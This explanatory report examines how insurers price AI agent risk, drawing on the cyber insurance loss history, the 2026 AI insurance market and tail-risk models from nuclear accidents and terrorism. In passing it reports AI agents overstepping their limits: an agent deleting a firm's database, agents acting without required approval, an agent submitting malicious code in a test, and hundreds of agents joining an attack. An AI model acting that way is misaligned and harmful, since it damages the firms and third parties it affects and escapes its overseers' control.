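The jump in the loss ratio in 2020 appears to have come from severity rather than frequency. Insurers had 21.3% more policies in force than a year earlier, but the average price of a policy rose by only 0.38%, according to NAIC (2021). There were 5.62 claims per 100 policies, almost the same as in 2019, according to Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*. Since neither price nor frequency had changed much, the higher loss ratio implies that the average claim cost about 50% more. The increase was larger for standalone cyber policies, where the average payment on a closed claim rose from $145,000 to $359,000, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch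 cited in Carrier Management (2021).

Cyber insurers had failed to price in a change in what criminals did. Early policies mostly covered stolen personal data, partly because US states required firms to report those breaches, which produced some data. Criminals then turned to locking firms' systems and demanding a ransom. Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021) reports an analysis by the rating agency AM Best in which ransomware accounted for 75% of cyber claims in 2020. Even with a long record of data breaches, an insurer could not have estimated how much a firm loses when its computers stop working.

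Insurers had some warning. AM Best found that claims had grown by an average of 39.2% a year over four years, while premiums had grown by 20%. But the 2019 loss ratio of 45% still looked comfortable. The worst losses on policies sold that year had yet to arrive, because a policy sold in December 2019 covered most of 2020. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* groups claims at the Lloyd's of London insurance market by the year the policy began, and projects that policies from 2015 will eventually have a loss ratio of 37%, and those from 2019 a ratio of 129%.

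Cyber insurers corrected their prices and terms abruptly. Premiums doubled or tripled for many customers, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). In 2021, total premiums for standalone policies rose by 94.7% while the number of policies rose by 31.8%, so the average premium rose by about 48%. Insurers often cut their limits to between $1 million and $3 million, and some made customers bear half of any ransomware loss. Organisations in risky fields such as health care and education had particular difficulty keeping their cover, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber insurance premiums rise as ransomware, hacks continue, GAO finds*.

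Higher prices took time to help because insurers earn a premium gradually over the life of a policy. They wrote $4.8 billion of premiums in 2021 but earned only $3.6 billion, and the loss ratio barely moved until 2022. It is hard to know how much of that year's improvement came from better pricing, since NAIC also mentions stricter terms and fewer ransomware losses among customers with improved security. Aon warned that attacks had since increased again.

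The industry as a whole survived a large pricing error, but loss ratios among the 20 largest insurers in 2021 ranged from slightly below zero to 130.6%. The errors were manageable because most policies lasted a year and had limits. An insurer that had promised $1 billion of ransomware cover at a fixed price for five years would have fared much worse.

### Pricing when the odds are unknown

Insurers distinguish a risk whose probabilities they know from one where the probabilities themselves are in doubt. The latter is called ambiguity, and insurers commonly charge extra for it. One simple rule is

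premium = (1 − w) × average estimate + w × worst plausible estimate,

where w reflects the insurer's caution.

In the running example, suppose the insurer thinks α is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1.2. Expected losses are then $3 million or $6 million respectively, and average $4.5 million. If w is 0.5, the premium is $5.25 million before expenses and profit. If α turns out to be 1.5, customers will have paid 75% more than their expected losses. The safest firms have the most reason to refuse this price, and if they leave, the remaining customers are riskier than the insurer assumed. AIUC's report describes this as a serious danger for agent insurance, because firms know far more about their own agents than insurers do.

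A low limit reduces the ambiguity. If the insurer pays at most $1 million per loss, its two estimates become $2.8 million and $4.0 million. The same rule gives a premium of $3.7 million, which is 9% above the average estimate instead of 17%.

Shorter policy terms help when the risk is changing quickly. Suppose expected losses grow by a factor of 2.33 a year, as in the earlier example, and the insurer sets its price from the loss rate on the day the policy starts. Over a one-year policy, expected losses would be about 57% higher than that price allows. If the insurer reset the price every quarter, the gap would be about 11%. Customers may dislike frequent price changes, since they buy insurance partly to make their costs predictable.

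Liability insurers can also write claims-made policies, which cover claims that arrive during the policy period. A policy priced in 2026 then doesn't have to cover a lawsuit filed in 2030. But a customer that can't renew may have no cover for past accidents that haven't yet led to a claim.

Usage-based premiums rise automatically as exposure grows, but the price per run still has to be updated when the failure rate or the cost of a failure changes. AIUC's report proposes paying claims only if the customer has kept up with current safety standards, so that a policy's requirements can change faster than the policy itself.

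Exclusions remove the parts of a risk that the insurer doesn't want to price. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. It is sensible for an insurer to avoid covering a system it has never assessed, but a firm that switches to a newer model halfway through the year could lose its cover without realising it.

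### The AI insurance market in 2026

By late 2026, several insurers and specialist agencies were selling cover for AI, mostly with modest limits. The table draws mainly on a survey by Leung and colleagues, who recorded what sellers said publicly, not what their contracts would pay.

| Seller | What it offers | Limit or starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Cover for errors by AI models, backing guarantees of their performance | Up to $50 million |
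| AIUC | Liability cover for AI agents, tied to an audit against its own standard | $50 million |
| Armilla | AI liability cover | $25 million since January 2026 |
| Testudo | AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's | Since January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability cover for small businesses | Since March 2026 |
| AXA XL | Generative AI cover added to cyber policies | Since October 2024 |
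| Cowbell | Cover for smaller US firms that use AI agents | From January 2027 |

Cowbell's policy is among those that most closely match the accidents discussed here. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy is designed for agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. It can cover misdirected transactions and runaway charges for AI use.

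Other insurers are withdrawing coverage. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Of the other two, one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other excludes injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

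A filing gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, so the number doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. AIG told The Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, carried by Hindustan Times). These exclusions matter little to a firm whose agent deletes the firm's own database, since general liability policies cover claims by other people. Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley has already filed a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies.

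Cyber insurers have been less eager to exclude AI. Reuters reports that most are clarifying their policy wording instead. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, argues that a company attacked by someone else's AI agent may well have a valid claim under its own cyber policy. The company that ran the agent is in a weaker position because its cyber policy won't automatically cover liability for attacking others.

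Much of the risk remains in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. These policies are often broad, which may benefit customers, but insurers' unpriced exposure grows as firms use more agents.

Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere. He also said there was too little capacity for the risks created by the AI boom. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that much "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Marsh arranges insurance and Testudo sells it, so both would benefit from a larger market, but the published limits support their claim of a shortage.

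### Can cover reach billions by 2030?

AIUC's report says that actuarial models will lag behind the technology, and also that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per customer by 2030. Both can be true if insurers can price from something other than past claims. The report proposes that they use tests, audits, usage data and continuous monitoring, and that they share incident data and agree on standards. It makes the 2030 figure conditional on this cooperation.

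Rapid change also helps insurers because it brings new evidence quickly. The report estimates that developers take about eight months to build, deploy and learn from an agent, compared with ten years for a car. If use grows by a factor of 4.4 each year, next year's use will be 3.4 times all use so far. Insurers could therefore keep re-estimating the frequency of ordinary accidents, particularly those whose costs become clear within months.

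In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), law professor Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Wolff doubt that insurers will do the necessary work. They point out that most cyber insurers still price by a customer's revenue and industry. Detailed technical assessments are expensive, and customers may prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to use similarly crude measures, which may keep the insurers solvent but give firms little reason to make their agents safer. They make an exception for risks that produce many visible accidents, such as self-driving car crashes.

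Schwarcz and Wolff mainly claim that insurance won't make AI much safer. The AI insurance market could still grow quickly while pricing stays crude, as the cyber market did. Schwarcz and Wolff disagree most with AIUC about whether competing insurers will insist on proper testing, and the cyber record favours them on this. AIUC itself says in its report that insurers might have spread basic security measures much earlier, and reduced ransomware losses, if competition had not weakened their bargaining position. It hopes that reinsurers and regulators will impose minimum requirements this time.

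Some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC's optimism about 2030 deserves the same caution. Large firms usually combine policies from several insurers. At today's maximum of $50 million per policy, $1 billion of cover would take 20 policies, and few insurers sell one that large.

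The report also recommends that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by failures at model providers, at least for now. That would make it easier to provide billions in cover, but it would leave out the kind of event most likely to hit many firms at once. The exclusion would also be hard to apply because, as the report acknowledges, without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way a customer had set it up.

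Insurers can probably offer useful cover for ordinary agent accidents well before they can price it accurately, provided they keep terms short and limits low. Pricing errors are much harder to recover from when limits are in the billions. Frequent repricing helps an insurer whose claims average 50% more than expected, but not one that has already lost $1 billion on a single policy.

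## Do small accidents say anything about catastrophic ones?

Small accidents help predict catastrophic ones if the same process causes both. Insurers can then use claims of thousands or millions of dollars to estimate how often a similar mistake would cost a billion. If catastrophes have different causes, an insurer could learn almost nothing about them from decades of smaller claims. Nobody yet knows which is true of AI agents, and the evidence from other fields is mixed.

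### The inference

Suppose an insurer fits a power law with index α to losses of around $1 million and extends it to $1 billion. Losses above $1 billion are then 1,000^α times rarer than losses above $1 million, which is about 32,000 times for α = 1.5 and 4,000 times for α = 1.2. This estimate is reliable only if α is accurate and the same power law holds across the thousandfold range in which the insurer has no data.

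The shape can change if a second process also causes large losses. Let ν be the annual rate of this second process and Y the cost of one of its events. The annual rate of losses above x is then

λ × P(X > x) + ν × P(Y > x).

Ordinary claims are evidence only about the first term. In the running example with α = 1.5, ordinary accidents would cause a loss above $1 billion about once in 316,000 years. If a second process caused such a loss once every 200 years on average, it would account for almost all of the risk of losses that large, but there would be a 95% chance that ten years of claims included none of its events.

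### Reasons to extend the tail

Power laws hold over very wide ranges in other fields. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) collects examples that include the energy of earthquakes, the area of landslides and the size of wars. The example closest to cyber losses is the theft of personal data, where the number of victims has a tail index of about 0.7, which stayed roughly the same as the record grew from 2003 to 2007. The usual explanation is that large events start the same way as small ones but don't stop, so small earthquakes, for example, are evidence about great ones.

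Researchers have made the same argument about terrorism. A 2009 report for the US Department of Defense estimated a 23% chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11 between 1968 and 2006. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) argues that this estimate is too low, because a single power law describes the smallest attacks badly. It fits the tail to the 994 attacks over 40 years that killed at least 10 people. With a tail index of 1.4, those attacks imply a chance of about 30%. In a *Rejoinder* to comments on that paper, Clauset and Woodard (2014) conclude that much less severe events may be enough to estimate the probability of large ones accurately.

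The best argument that small agent accidents help predict catastrophic ones is that the two may differ mainly in what the agent could reach. If the credential that the PocketOS agent found had belonged to a hospital or a payment company, the same deletion could have cost far more. An insurer could then estimate the rate of mistakes from small accidents and the possible losses from a list of what agents have permission to change. Suppose agents wrongly delete something once in a million runs, and one run in 10,000 takes place on a system whose loss would cost $1 billion. A billion-dollar deletion would happen once in 10 billion runs. This estimate is probably too high, since firms usually guard their most valuable systems better.

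Near misses can also help estimate how often catastrophes will happen. Safety engineers call a near miss a precursor when it completes part of the chain of events that leads to a disaster. For each near miss, an analyst estimates the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed and let it become a catastrophe. The sum of these probabilities over a year is the expected number of catastrophes that year. If each of the running example's 300 near misses a year had a 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the insurer should expect about one catastrophe every 333 years.

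Nuclear operators have many near misses to study. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*). AI agents have also had near misses, as in UK AISI's test in July 2026, when a software maintainer refused malicious code that an agent had submitted. To estimate the risk of a disaster from that case, an analyst would need to know how often maintainers would accept such code and how often accepted code would lead to disaster. The first is easy to study, but the second depends on steps that nobody has observed.

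### Reasons not to

Sornette calls an extreme event a "dragon-king" if it is much larger than the power law predicts and has a different cause from smaller events. For example, when a material is under stress, small cracks release energy in amounts that follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more than the largest crack before it. Stock market crashes are another example. A 10% fall in one day happens about once in four years on the Nasdaq, so three in a row should happen about once in 4 million years if the days are independent. Crashes of that size are much more common because one fall sets off the next.

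One agent's failure could trigger failures in others in the same way. Suppose each failing agent causes R others to fail on average. If R is below 1, the chain eventually stops, and its average length is 1/(1 − R), which is 2 agents when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, a chain can keep growing until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses thresholds of this general kind. When a system fluctuates near a threshold, the probability of a disaster can depend mostly on the chance of crossing it. A model fitted to accidents from well below the threshold would underestimate the tail, although lengthening chains would be a useful warning.

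A simpler problem is that past accidents don't reflect agents' new capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help, according to AIUC's report. Accidents from 2025 involved agents that couldn't do this. New permissions have the same effect, since an agent allowed to send payments can lose money that it couldn't lose when it was only allowed to draft them.

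*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) tested a similar extrapolation on 21 openly available language models. The researchers fitted a curve to the severity of each model's errors on easy questions, then used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance (rank correlation 0.44), but they were within a factor of 1.5 for only four models and too low for the other 17. The slope of the curve was about the same for easy and hard questions, but errors of every severity were more common on hard ones. The study measured wrong answers rather than financial losses, but firms are also giving agents harder work each year, so an insurer could estimate α correctly and still badly underestimate the number of large losses.

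Safeguards can distort the record in the same direction. Suppose an undo button prevents 90% of losses below $1 million and none of the larger ones, because the largest losses come from deletions that nobody notices in time. The insurer would see its claims fall by about 90%. If it cut its whole forecast by the same proportion, it would expect a tenth as many large losses, even though their number had not changed.

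Caps work the other way, since a fitted tail can predict losses larger than a firm's assets or a policy's limit.

### The nuclear record

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, which Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette published in its final form in 2017, is the most detailed study of extreme accidents in one industry. They counted any accident at a nuclear site that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The cost of each accident included cleanup, lost output, fines and compensation, plus $6 million for each death. They used only accidents above $20 million to study the tail, because records of smaller ones are less complete.

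Nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer from the 1970s onwards and settled at about 0.003 per reactor a year, or just over one a year worldwide. The distribution of costs changed soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to the 2015 draft, the median fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier, with an index between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who followed only typical accidents would have seen them become rarer and cheaper, but Chernobyl and Fukushima, which both happened after the change, together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

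The researchers suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They add that better reporting of smaller accidents may explain part of the lower median. If they are right about the reforms, a decline in moderate agent accidents would be weak evidence that catastrophes were becoming less likely.

The clearest sign of dragon-kings is in the radiation released, which the study measures on a scale where each point is a tenfold increase. Releases scoring between 2 and 5 follow a power law. Four accidents (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) score between 7 and 8, and none scores between 5 and 7. A model that treated the largest accidents as a separate group fitted significantly better, although it used only 15 accidents.

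The evidence from costs is weaker. In the draft, a test on the three costliest accidents gave a probability of about 10% that an ordinary power law would produce such extremes, which is too high to rule out a power law by the usual standard. The published version reports a significant departure from the power law in costs as well. But it also implies a much higher cost for Chernobyl than the draft's figure of roughly $30 billion, so the result may depend partly on the estimated cost of one accident.

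Critics doubt that dragon-kings are a separate class. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, examined American insurance losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The three largest came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. Two of them looked like outliers against a Pareto curve fitted to all the losses, but none of the three did against a power law fitted only to the tail. Janczura and Weron conclude that dragon-kings are "a model dependent feature".

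Small samples make this worse. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) simulated samples of 30 events with no outliers. When the true tail was moderately heavier than the assumed one, tests that should have given a false alarm 10% of the time did so 30% to 50% of the time. A standard check failed to detect the wrong assumption in about half of the samples. An insurer with 30 agent claims therefore couldn't tell from sizes alone whether its largest loss had a special cause, and would have to investigate what happened.

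Engineers had estimated the risk of nuclear accidents by listing scenarios and assigning each a probability. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares those estimates with actual losses. The estimated risk almost disappears beyond $1 billion, while the recorded losses continue along a power law with no visible limit. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022), a later study of accident precursors, also found a separate runaway regime for the largest events. It attributes 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant, which a record of faults inside the plant would largely miss.

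### Can an event with no record have a probability?

The reinsurer Gen Re argues that nobody can put a probability on the worst AI losses. It relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. According to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world*, Knight called it risk when the distribution of outcomes is known, and uncertainty when a situation is so unusual that probabilities are difficult or impossible to assign.

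Gen Re illustrates this with two urns, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. One holds 19 blue marbles and one amber, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and a bet on it can be priced fairly. The other also holds 20 marbles, but frosted glass hides how many are amber. Gen Re puts the failure of a widely used AI model in the second urn. Such a failure has not happened on a large scale, so there are no data from which to estimate its frequency or fit a loss distribution. A model can still produce a figure, but it will be based only on the modeller's assumption.

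The two curves compared earlier support this view. Both fit the same ordinary losses, but for the running portfolio, the Pareto curve with α = 1.2 implies a $1 billion loss once in 10,000 years, while the lognormal curve implies one in hundreds of billions of years.

Gen Re advises handling such losses through policy wording instead of price. Lloyd's of London already does this for one kind of catastrophe by requiring standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks.

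A Bayesian would reply that people have to act on some probability whether or not they state it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion accident. The safeguard is worth buying, judged by average losses alone, if the annual chance of the accident is above 1%. A government that refuses to pay is behaving as if the chance were lower. It also can't exclude the accident from its responsibilities the way an insurer can exclude it from a policy. The government would do better to state a wide range of probabilities and revise that range as evidence arrives.

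For example, someone who considers every possible mixture in the frosted urn equally likely would give amber a 50% chance on the first draw. After ten blue marbles, each returned to the urn, the chance of amber falls to about 6%. The initial 50% was only an assumption, but ten draws were enough to correct most of it.

There are far fewer catastrophes to learn from. Suppose a government considers three annual rates for a $1 billion agent accident equally likely: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The average is 3.7% a year. After two years without such an accident, it falls only to 3.3%. Gen Re is therefore right that the figure is still mostly assumption. An insurer that can limit its losses by contract has little reason to base a price on it. But for anyone who can't avoid the risk, it's better to state the assumption so that other people can challenge it.

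### What would change a billion-dollar forecast?

Public forecasts of AI disasters exist, but they cover AI in general rather than agents specifically. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 135 forecasters had answered *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* as of January 2025, and they gave a 75% chance to an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A month earlier, a smaller group on Metaculus gave a 25% chance to one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. If the dollar thresholds decided both questions, the two answers would imply a tail index of about 0.3, which means a heavier tail than even the nuclear one. Either the forecasters expected disasters of a special kind, or few of them had compared the two questions.

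A small prediction market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, put the chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 at 34% in July 2025. By October it had fallen to 25%, though more than half of that fall could reflect three months passing without such an incident. The chance by 2030 stayed at 71%.

If large losses lie on the same curve as small ones, the most useful evidence for such forecasts from the accidents of 2025 and 2026 would be the number of losses between $10 million and about $100 million. The table shows the expected number over two years, assuming the earlier invented figure of a million agent accidents a year above $10,000 across the whole economy.

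| Size of loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Above $10 million | 63 | 500 |
| Above $100 million | 2 | 32 |
| Above $1 billion | 0.06 | 2 |

No documented agent accident from these years is known to have cost more than $100 million. With a million accidents a year, an α of 1.2 would predict 32 such losses in two years. If firms could not have hidden that many, an α of 1.2 would already be hard to believe. But with only 10,000 accidents a year, the same α would predict 0.3 such losses in two years, and their absence would be little evidence against it. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the number of ordinary accidents and the size of the large ones, and the public record contains neither.

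If catastrophes have a separate cause, another thousand deletions like PocketOS's would hardly change the forecast, because they would be about equally likely whether the rate of catastrophes was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Accidents that are much more likely under one of these rates than the others are more useful to a forecaster. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, may be one. If such an attack is five times as likely when the true rate is 1 in 10 as it is under either of the lower rates, the government's estimate would rise from 3.3% to about 7% a year. The factor of five is a judgement, and Gen Re could fairly object to it. But researchers could partly test it, for example by measuring whether chains of agents setting one another off are getting longer.

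Under Gen Re's approach, more small accidents wouldn't let an insurer price the catastrophe. But an accident that revealed how many customers depend on one supplier would change the estimated maximum loss, and so the limits the insurer should set.

The absence of a billion-dollar accident so far is weak evidence that there won't be one next year, because use is growing so fast. If agent use grows as fast as AIUC's usage index, next year's use will be 3.4 times all use so far. By the rule of three, having had no such accidents is consistent with a rate of up to three in the same amount of use, or up to about ten next year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the lack of accidents so far doesn't establish that.

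### Deaths and irreversible harm

A forecast of a $1 billion loss also depends on what counts towards the billion. The insured loss may be a small part of the total, and deaths are hard to convert into dollars. The nuclear study values each death at $6 million, while the prediction market uses $10 million. Metaculus's first question equates 100 deaths with $1 billion, or $10 million each, and its second equates 1,000 deaths with $200 billion, or $200 million each.

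Even if every death is assigned the same dollar value, a total in dollars can hide deaths among other costs. Wheatley and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion and cite at least 573 deaths caused by the evacuation. At $6 million each, those deaths add $3.4 billion, about 2% of the total. An accident that killed the same number of people but damaged little property would look about 50 times smaller. Counting only deaths would leave out most of what Fukushima cost, and deaths from long-term illness are hard to attribute. Deaths and financial losses therefore need separate frequencies and severities.

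Whether an accident looks extreme can depend on the scale used to measure it. Three Mile Island is in the top group for radiation but is not a cost outlier, probably because there was less property nearby to damage. For agents, counting the systems an attack reached might reveal a runaway process earlier than measuring its costs.

Direct damage can also be much smaller than the economic harm that follows. In its report, AIUC warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown. Insurers could worsen the slowdown by withdrawing cover. After 9/11 they withdrew cover for terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

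Money is least useful as a measure when the harm can't be undone. It can rebuild a database or replace lost income, but it can't reverse a death or the permanent loss of control over a critical system. Expected annual loss is useful because good years help pay for bad ones, but a society that could not recover from an event would have no later good years to offset the loss.
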